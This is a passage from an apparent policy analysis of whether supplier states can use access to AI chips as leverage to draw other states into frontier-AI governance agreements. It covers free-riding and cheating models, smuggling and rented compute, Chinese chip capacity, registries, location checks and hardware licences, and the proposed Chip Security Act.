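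If the supplier convinced the ally that q was 0.8, the figure would rise to 7.5 and the ally would join, much as Drezner's argument suggests. But the supplier would have to be willing to carry out the threat against a friend. An offer of chips may work best on states between these extremes, which believe that Washington would sell to them if they complied and refuse if they did not.

Drezner later turned from threats to rewards in *The trouble with carrots* (1999), which argues that governments prefer inducements only in rather special circumstances. It considers both the transaction costs of such bargains and expected conflict. The transaction costs would be considerable for chips, because the parties would have to define compliance, check it and agree on what the supplier owes. Buyers would still worry that a later government might change the licensing policy.

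### Clubs and free-riding

Suppliers can withhold chips from a state that stays out of an agreement, but that state still benefits from the members' restraint, so r includes only the security that depends on whether the state joins. If an agreement gives a state security worth 20, but the state would get 19 of that without joining, its r is only 1. A state with no frontier developers will usually be in this position. r could be much larger for the United States or China, because if either refused to join, the other might abandon the agreement.

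Enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing is called free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied it in climate policy and concluded that an ambitious agreement has to penalise non-participants. He lists four conditions for a successful club:

- Its members share something that has the character of a public good.
- The arrangement, including the dues, benefits each member.
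- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
- No member wants to leave.

Nordhaus finds that climate coalitions without penalties stay small or do little. In a simplified version of his model with identical countries, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. As a coalition grows, each member has to make larger emissions cuts for the benefit of all the others, so leaving while the others keep cutting becomes more tempting.

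Nordhaus's example for the United States has the same parts as the joining condition. If members agreed on a carbon price of $25 per ton, joining would raise American spending on emission cuts by $11.6 billion a year (k) and save the country $3.4 billion a year in climate damage (r), a net loss of $8.2 billion a year. He then adds a 4 percent tariff on everything members import from non-members. The tariff makes joining more attractive by $52.3 billion a year, turning the loss into a gain of $44.1 billion.

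Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion comes from tariffs that the United States would avoid. The other $36.7 billion would come from its own tariffs on the remaining non-members. Nordhaus regards this as a great advantage, because members profit from imposing the penalty and so have no reason to leave it to others. With a chip embargo, the supplier gives up sales, so his third condition is harder to meet and members would be more tempted to make exceptions. However, refusing chips directly limits a non-party's ability to build dangerous systems, whereas a general tariff does little to reduce its emissions unless it joins.

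Nordhaus also simulated how 15 regions would respond to 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, all or most regions joined even when the tariff was low. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and because so few joined, the penalty for staying out was small. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target.

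Much the same could happen in a chip agreement if strict terms drove away a supplier state. Its departure would lower q for every state still outside, and some of them might then no longer need to join. Nordhaus's numbers do not apply to chips, because he used data on trade and emissions and assumed that non-members would not retaliate and that governments would maximise national economic welfare.

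Nordhaus also left out payments between members, because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three states divide a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then win over one of the two by offering it more than 110, and the cycle can repeat. Agreements that share revenue or ration scarce chips among members could be unstable in the same way if members can reopen the division. O'Keefe's proposal includes benefit-sharing, so it would need some protection against this instability. Nordhaus does make an exception for poor countries, which he would not expect to take on the same obligations as rich ones.

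### Signing without complying

A state that gains from signing may gain more by cheating. In the first example of the joining condition, p is 0.9 and G is 10, so an honest member expects a gain of 9 from chips, or 6 after subtracting 3 for its commitments. A state that spends only 1, on reports and a regulator with no real powers, is left with 8 if nobody catches it. If it is found noncompliant before delivery, it gets no chips and loses the 1 it spent.

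With a 20 percent chance of detection, the pretender's expected gain is 0.8 × 9 − 1, or 6.2, slightly more than an honest member gains. At 30 percent it falls to 5.3, less than an honest member gains. The break-even point is about 22 percent. A better offer of chips also makes honesty more attractive, because the pretender would lose more if caught. This holds only if there is some chance of detection; otherwise, the offer attracts honest and dishonest members equally.

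According to Baldwin, a state hoping for a reward has more reason to produce evidence of its compliance than one trying only to avoid punishment. This could make chip agreements somewhat easier to monitor, because buyers would want to open their records. But he notes that a state may falsify the evidence, so the supplier still needs its own way to check it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a harder case, in which NATO members and China agree to limit training but cannot technically halt one another's AI development. Finke expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because material penalties would be minor. Making chip access conditional on compliance would add a material penalty for states that import their chips. It would do much less to restrain the United States, which has the most control over chip supply and could break the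 agreement without losing its own chips.

Finke argues that a right to withdraw should make states more willing to sign, because governments may change their minds about AI quickly and will want a plausible way out. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly as long as companies took to complete the fastest-built frontier data-centre facility to date. In a chip agreement, a long notice period could let a departing state stockpile chips, unless deliveries stopped as soon as it announced its departure.

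### An agreement between rivals that may cheat

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when two rival countries, one six months behind the other, would accept a pause in frontier AI that either might secretly break. Chips are not part of the bargain. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do best if it advanced while the other waited, so without monitoring both race.

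Five quantities determine whether a country can do better. Its payoff is C from a joint pause, R from a race, and T from a secret advance that the other country fails to answer in time. The response window, w, is the number of months in which the other country can still react. The monitoring cost, η, is each country's cost per unit of monitoring intensity, where monitoring at intensity m would produce an average of m findings per month against a cheater.

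The agreement has to pass two tests. Monitoring must be intense enough to make cheating unprofitable, which requires m to be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat. It must also cost no more than the country gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. A pause is therefore possible only if

**ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.**

When the countries differ, the higher of their two minimum monitoring intensities must not exceed the lower of their two maximums. That is, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must burden each country no more than cooperation benefits it. The joining condition similarly requires a state's gain to be at least as large as the burden of its commitments.

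In Gan's main example, a country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats gets 1 if the other country catches it in time and 3.2 if not. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). With a window of 12 months, this takes 0.032 findings per month. The countries would pay for up to 0.056, so an agreement is possible. But deterrence at the minimum rate is weak, since an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

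The window also shrinks during the pause, from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up with the frozen leader faster. In the main example, the countries can sustain the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost month 32, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

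These dates depend heavily on assumed values. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and strategic control, which affect every payoff. With the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the calibration, the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear the leader's response.

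Even when the condition holds, both countries may still race, because neither gains by stopping alone. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the damage a country may suffer when a rival's inspectors learn about its laboratories and data centres. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this danger helps explain why arms control is rare. For many governments, this damage could be the largest part of k, and including it would make the condition harder to meet.

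Adding chips to such a bargain would make cooperation more valuable, so the countries would pay for more monitoring, but it would also give a member more compute for a secret advance. When Gan assumes that compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last month in which the countries can sustain the agreement falls from about month 19 to month 11.

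## How firm is the suppliers' hold, and can it last?

In late 2026 the supplier states can still keep almost any country from training frontier AI, so a country that wants to do this has a poor outside option in the joining condition. They have much less power over a country that mainly wants to run models others have trained. Such a country often has a tolerable outside option.

### Who controls each step

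O'Keefe's estimate that the United States and its allies hold more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain dates from 2024, and value is a weak measure of leverage. A company can earn little of the chain's revenue and still be able to stop production. Belfield instead counted makers and found that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, whereas each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 makers.

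The table below compares the suppliers with their closest Chinese competitors. The Huawei estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The entries for Chinese manufacturing and memory come from *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum of when China will no longer need foreign chips.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Closest Chinese competitor |
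|---|---|---|
| **Chip design** | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American | Huawei, with less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute output in 2026 |
| **Fabrication** | TSMC | SMIC, which can reach the 7-nanometre and early 5-nanometre generations |
| **Extreme ultraviolet lithography** | ASML, with the whole market | No commercial machine |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Chinese memory is about one generation behind |

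Belfield's count no longer fits chip design. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five large designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Google's share is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But this competition does little to weaken the suppliers' hold, because four of the five designers are subject to the same American export law, and a buyer that turns from Nvidia to Google still needs the US government's permission.

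The states that suppliers might want to bring into an agreement have few chips today. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

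A state that stops receiving chips also falls behind quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's capacity to run AI agents, by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year. This supports Belfield's argument that chips soon become uncompetitive, and suggests it applies both to states that train models and to those that only run them.

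### Chinese chips

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It attributes Huawei's low production mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign memory, Huawei's compute output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, even if it made more chips every year, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. The American limits on memory sales to China, which also apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, may therefore matter as much as the restrictions on finished chips.

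The gap is also visible in data centres. Huawei has one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on its Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Futurum is much more optimistic about China. It expects the country to become independent in ordinary memory by 2027, in the newest high-bandwidth memory by 2028, and in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Its evidence includes a rise in Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. This is hard to reconcile with a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which gives $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025 and an expected $12 billion for 2026. The 2026 forecast averages $3 billion a quarter, well below Futurum's figure for the last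 quarter of 2025. Revenue is in any case a poor guide to computing power, since a company whose customers cannot easily buy from Nvidia can charge more for a weaker chip.

Software also holds China back. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's programming tools are mature, while the Chinese equivalents are unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, although they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed training of a DeepSeek model, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

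Huawei has few chips to spare for export as long as Chinese companies want more than it can make. If it sold half its 2026 output abroad, those exports would equal less than 2 percent of what Nvidia produces. Huawei could still be a real alternative for a small state that wants a few thousand chips, but its exports would be far too small for a state planning a very large data centre.

### Smuggled chips

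Estimates of chip smuggling into China are large and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range rests mostly on reported cases, while anything higher depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

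Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though it could have other explanations.

An earlier study by CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, cites 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion for the same year. That figure is within CNAS's range but is more precise than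 the evidence supports.

Smuggling on this scale helps China considerably but doesn't bring it close to the American level. The median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025 is a third of what Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026. A state considering an agreement would also find smuggling a poor long-term substitute for legal access, because it would need new chips every year and could lose its legal supply if suppliers found out.

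The US government tightened its controls in November 2026. Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump authorised, for the third time that year, a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled. The licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries followed within days, according to Reuters and the Associated Press. A week later, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible diversion. Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws. It is too early to tell how much smuggling these measures will stop.

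### Rented chips

Chinese companies could rent access to chips instead of smuggling them. Existing controls covered physical shipments but left a large gap for remote use, and Chinese developers trained models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Trump administration delayed replacing the Biden-era rule.

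Chinese companies could potentially rent from a pool of compute much larger than China's own stock. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025 and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million in total. Renting a tenth of the available pool would give Chinese companies nearly 50% more compute.

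The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several of its sites.

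Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Some of the largest in China also develop AI, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how well officials can separate the two uses.

The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can close the account of a customer who rents its chips, whereas a chip smuggled into China keeps working there. Cloud access therefore gives a non-party a good outside option only as long as the suppliers tolerate it.

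### Better algorithms and open models

Suppliers have no such control over progress in software. Egan estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a state could use a fixed stock of chips about 2.8 times as effectively each year. But the leaders benefit from the same improvements and keep buying chips.

As a rough calculation, suppose a state has as much training compute as the leaders when suppliers cut it off, and the leaders' clusters then grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales. The leaders' effective compute would grow by 2.5 × 2.8, or about 7-fold a year, while the state's would grow 2.8-fold. After two years, the state would be about 11 months behind the leaders in the models it could train, and it would fall almost six months further behind each year after that. A state that started with a hundredth of the leaders' compute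 would be about 28 months behind when the cutoff began. These delays would be longer if the leaders kept their methods secret.

A state cut off from new chips can also download an open-weight model instead of training its own. The developer of such a model has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In the calculation above, even the state that began level with the leaders would be more than four months behind after about nine months without new chips. From then on, it would get a better model by downloading one than by training its own.

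This option depends on developers with plenty of chips continuing to publish their models, which the US government seems to want. According to people quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models. A government that encourages such models lets non-parties use the results of training even while it denies them the chips to train their own.

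An open model still needs chips to run. Suppose 10 million people each receive 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day from a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. At about two operations per weight, this takes 2 × 10²² operations a day. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in practice runs at a fifth of that speed, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the service would need about 1,200 chips. A small state could probably obtain that many without joining a governance arrangement. If each person instead had AI agents producing a million tokens a day, the state would need about 120,000 chips and would depend on the suppliers again.

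The substitutes therefore meet different needs:

| Substitute | For training | For running models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese chips** | Partly, at extra cost | Yes, where available | Memory supply and total output |
| **Smuggled chips** | Yes | Yes | Quantity and risk of discovery |
| **Rented chips** | Yes | Yes | Suppliers can end access |
| **Better algorithms** | Reduce the number needed | Often reduce the number needed | Leaders benefit too |
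| **Open-weight models** | Remove the need to train one's own, with a delay | No | Developers may stop publishing |

None of these alternatives replaces chips for running models but not for training. Chinese chips come closest, because developers avoid them mainly for training. Better algorithms do not replace any chips by themselves.

### Why suppliers need one another

A state that controls any one step in the supply chain can block delivery of finished AI chips, so a reliable promise of chips needs all the supplier states to cooperate. Suppose that each of the five main supplier states would keep such a promise with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all five would keep it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. In the joining condition, with G = 10 and q = 0.8, the drop from 0.95 to 0.77 lowers the value of better access from 7.5 to 5.7.

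Where companies in several countries can supply the same product, denying it to a buyer also requires their governments to act together. High-bandwidth memory, for example, comes from South Korea and the United States. If each government independently had a 0.9 probability of refusing a certain buyer, the probability that both would refuse is 0.81. American rules on foreign-made goods reduce this problem for chips and memory, but governments still disagree over chipmaking machines. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The bills' sponsors evidently think the allies' current limits are looser.

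Each supplier loses different sales when it withholds its products or services. American designers lose customers for finished chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a projection that the Chinese market will reach $67 billion by 2030. TSMC loses manufacturing orders, South Korean companies lose memory sales, and Dutch and Japanese companies lose sales of machines and related servicing.

Chip designers currently lose less by refusing a sale because chips are scarce. CNAS (2026) argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. If that is right, Nvidia can sell a chip it withholds from China to another buyer and lose little revenue. If production caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose a sale with each refusal and have more reason to press for exceptions. Makers of chipmaking machines may feel this pressure sooner, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy from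 them has a strong reason to help a Chinese competitor develop a replacement.

American agencies also sometimes disagree with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule, though Commerce issued it. A buyer estimating q has to guess which department will prevail.

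### Pressure through rare earths

China can also withhold rare earths, a group of metals that the supplier states need for magnets, electronics and AI hardware. It controls much of the supply, and in 2025 it cut off shipments of rare earths and magnets to the United States in response to American restrictions. SemiAnalysis reports that Lutnick described resuming Nvidia's sales to China as necessary to restart these shipments. If his account is accurate, China obtained chips by withholding these materials, without making any commitment about AI.

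Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in late 2025. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The timing suggests a connection with the truce but does not prove one. A year later, Washington accused Beijing of failing to honour the truce and urged it to export more rare earths to the United States and to allies such as Japan, according to Business Today. The new chip rule came out three days before the two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen. Trump said his officials were split between those who wanted to be friendly with China and those who wanted "a blowup".

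Few other states could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, so this leverage mainly protects China. It could still weaken an agreement for everyone. If Washington trades chip access for minerals, it has less to offer in exchange for safety commitments, and other buyers learn that a state can get chips without making such commitments. China could also press Japan or the Netherlands separately, and the supplier most dependent on Chinese minerals might give way first.

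The dependence is mutual, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. The supplier states are trying to reduce their exposure. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, have agreed to treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility and to set up working groups on weak points. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so these efforts will not help much in the next dispute.

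### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other business figures close to Trump argue that selling advanced American chips to China weakens Beijing's incentive to learn to make its own, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure*. Their opponents in Congress and the administration want to cut China off from the chips that power the leading models. If Huang is right, refusing to sell China these chips shortens the time during which suppliers can offer access as an incentive.

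Several developments fit his argument. Huawei's AI chip sales have risen steeply since the United States tightened its controls in 2023, partly because Chinese companies are looking for alternatives to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese developers adapted to the shortage, for example by processing many users' requests together to get more out of each chip. CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. A prototype is still a long way from a machine that can run reliably in a factory, but these machines are the suppliers' firmest chokepoint.

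However, China wanted to be independent before the controls began. According to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*, its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, five years before the American rule of October 2022, and a newer state fund of about $138 billion invests in semiconductors and other technologies. Beijing continued to promote domestic chips after Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, and Huawei still expected its revenue to grow by 60 percent in 2026. This only partly tests Huang's argument, because deliveries of the H200 stalled for a time and Chinese officials had little reason to trust that the permission would last.

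The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers and money, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits what it can produce for them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's estimates support his first claim and suggest that the limits on production have so far outweighed the boost to demand. Nobody can observe how Chinese industry would have developed without controls, so the size of either effect remains a guess.

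In principle, suppliers could sell China chips while still refusing to sell it the machines that make them. That would take customers from Huawei without helping it produce more chips. But it would also give Chinese developers the compute that the controls are meant to deny them, and China would have less to gain from an agreement that offered chips in return for commitments.

Belfield expects that building his proposed institutions "may take years or decades". If Futurum's forecast is right, China could supply itself in only one or two years, and perhaps supply other states soon afterwards. Epoch AI's forecast, which ends in 2030, has the suppliers' hold lasting at least until then, and it could last considerably longer. This forecast is more convincing because of its account of the memory shortage, but it depends on Washington keeping its limits on memory, and on the Netherlands and Japan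 continuing to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

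## How can access stay conditional after delivery?

Suppliers' control over chip production, while it lasts, mainly covers chips they have not yet delivered. Suppose a state joins an agreement, receives 30,000 AI chips and a year later starts a training run that the agreement forbids. The supplier can refuse the next order, but the delivered chips keep working. At the speed assumed in the opening section, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five and a half weeks.

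A supplier can try to keep access conditional in four ways. It can deliver the chips in stages, register and inspect them, build controls into them, or rent out computing power instead of selling the hardware. All four help the supplier deal with a buyer that breaks its promises, but most also leave the buyer more exposed if the supplier breaks its own.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working prototypes or products, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept without a clear way to build it. The paper does not rate staged deliveries, but it does rate the export controls they rely on.

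| Method | What the supplier learns | What it can stop | How fast | What the buyer gives up | Readiness, per Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staged deliveries** | Nothing | Future chips | At the next delivery | The chance to stockpile | Export controls: deployable |
| **Registry and inspections** | Where chips are and, with inspectors, roughly what they do | Nothing, unless inspectors may cut the power | Weeks, or at once with inspectors on site | Secrecy about its data centres | Inspections: deployable; registry: near-term |
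| **Location checks** | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing | Can raise an alarm soon after a chip moves | Some privacy | In software: near-term |
| **Limits on linking chips** | Nothing | Large training runs | From the day of delivery | The option of frontier training | Outside the chip: near-term; inside it: speculative |
| **Licences that expire** | Whether a chip's permission is current | Most or all use | When the current licence runs out | Independence from whoever renews it | Requires R&D |
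| **Cloud access** | Who rents how much, and the pattern of use | All use | Almost at once | Ownership, and some control over its data | Deployable |

### Delivering in stages

The UAE plans to import 500,000 chips a year. If suppliers needed three months to discover a breach and stop deliveries, another 125,000 chips would arrive in the meantime. Smaller batches wouldn't reduce that number if chips kept arriving at the same average rate. A slower delivery schedule would, as would a rule that holds each batch until someone has checked the previous one.

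Both cost the buyer money. A company that has built halls and power lines for 100,000 chips loses money every month that half the halls stand empty. If the supplier stops deliveries halfway, for good reasons or bad, the buyer has paid for a data centre it cannot fill. A careful government would include this risk in k, the cost of its commitments in the joining condition.

Chips become outdated quickly, so delivering them in stages works best on a state that wants to stay at the frontier of AI for years. It does little to stop a state that needs only one forbidden training run and already has enough chips for it.

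### Counting and inspecting chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips. They ask whether each task remains possible as violations require less compute, but do not rate its readiness.

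They expect checking declared work at monitored sites and tracking new chips to remain manageable. At a monitored site, inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them.

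Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think about a million of the 20.2 million chips in the Epoch AI data they use may have no traceable owner.

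This is a serious problem for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which requires states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The smallest site that satellites reliably find has about 10,000 H100s, or 625 times as many. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site of that size could reach the proposal's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, and 10²⁶ in under four months.

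The gap matters less for a state that had few chips when it joined. If suppliers track every new chip, a state can hide only chips it already owned, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search for hidden chips is then needed only when the state joins. A registry could therefore cover nearly all the chips in most potential member states. It would cover a much smaller share in China, which already has a large stock and makes its own.

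A registry shows who should have a chip, and an inspection shows whether they still do, but neither directly shows what the chip is computing. Inspections also take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous unless inspectors stay on site. Software can help identify what chips are being used for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, that result comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who try to disguise what their chips are computing.

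### Building the condition into the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could do some of this checking remotely. Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can run as software on existing chips such as the H100.

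A supplier could also limit which chips can exchange data quickly with each other. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to do this, so a chip that communicates fast only with a fixed group of others would be useful for running models but poor for frontier training. The supplier would not have to monitor or disable anything after the sale, which could make the limit easier to accept for a state that only wants chips for public services. But such chips do not exist yet, and developers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

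Licences that expire come closest to making access fully conditional. The chip periodically needs a new cryptographic permission, and without it the chip slows down or stops. In one design that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 percent of its performance. With a 90-day licence, a violator could keep using its chips for up to 90 days after the supplier decided to cut it off. A one-day licence would reduce that delay to at most a day, but a failure at the licensing office could then stop every honest buyer's chips within a day.

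Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside the chip, and that these would take four more years to become widespread. If development began in 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2031 and 2034. Epoch AI's forecast of the suppliers' lead runs only to 2030, so by then the suppliers might have lost some of the leverage needed to impose them.

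The last four years may be too pessimistic. If chip sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism, these chips would make up about 60 percent of all compute ever sold after one year and 84 percent after two. Older chips would still work but would matter less each year.

No mechanism will withstand a government with specialised laboratories and unlimited time. Ansari argues that it does not have to, because attacking thousands of chips one by one would be extremely expensive and a good design would leave traces that an inspector could find later. IAEA nuclear inspectors also rely on finding traces of tampering. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would therefore supplement inspections but could not replace them.

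### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring the simplest of these checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of early December it had not yet voted on this one. The final text was still unpublished, though Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little.

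The most detailed recent version is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the Act's sponsors, offered in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Several kinds would qualify:

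- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by software;
- other methods that the department finds convincing.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report a failed check once they have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Two years after enactment, it would have to consider whether stronger mechanisms were needed.

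An American cloud company in Malaysia could thus satisfy the law with its own statements, while a Malaysian competitor might have to accept audits or tracking. The licensing rule of November 2026 also favors American owners.

A draft of the bill published by the House Rules Committee in July 2025 also suggests a reward for better security, which could bring more partner countries "streamlined and larger shipments". The June text only asks the department for recommendations on such flexibility. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expects the committee's version to lead to more licence refusals. It estimates that the extra work for BIS would require ten employees and $12 million through 2031, which is a small staff for a worldwide system of checks.

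For a governance agreement, the Act's main weakness is that it covers where chips are but almost none of what they are used for. A government could train a forbidden model in the data centre named on its licence and still pass every location check. Inspectors could build on the registry and the audits, but somebody would have to add a condition about AI and a way to check it.

### Kill switches and distrust

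Some American politicians and commentators wanted chips that a government could turn off. In August 2025, Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use those features too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

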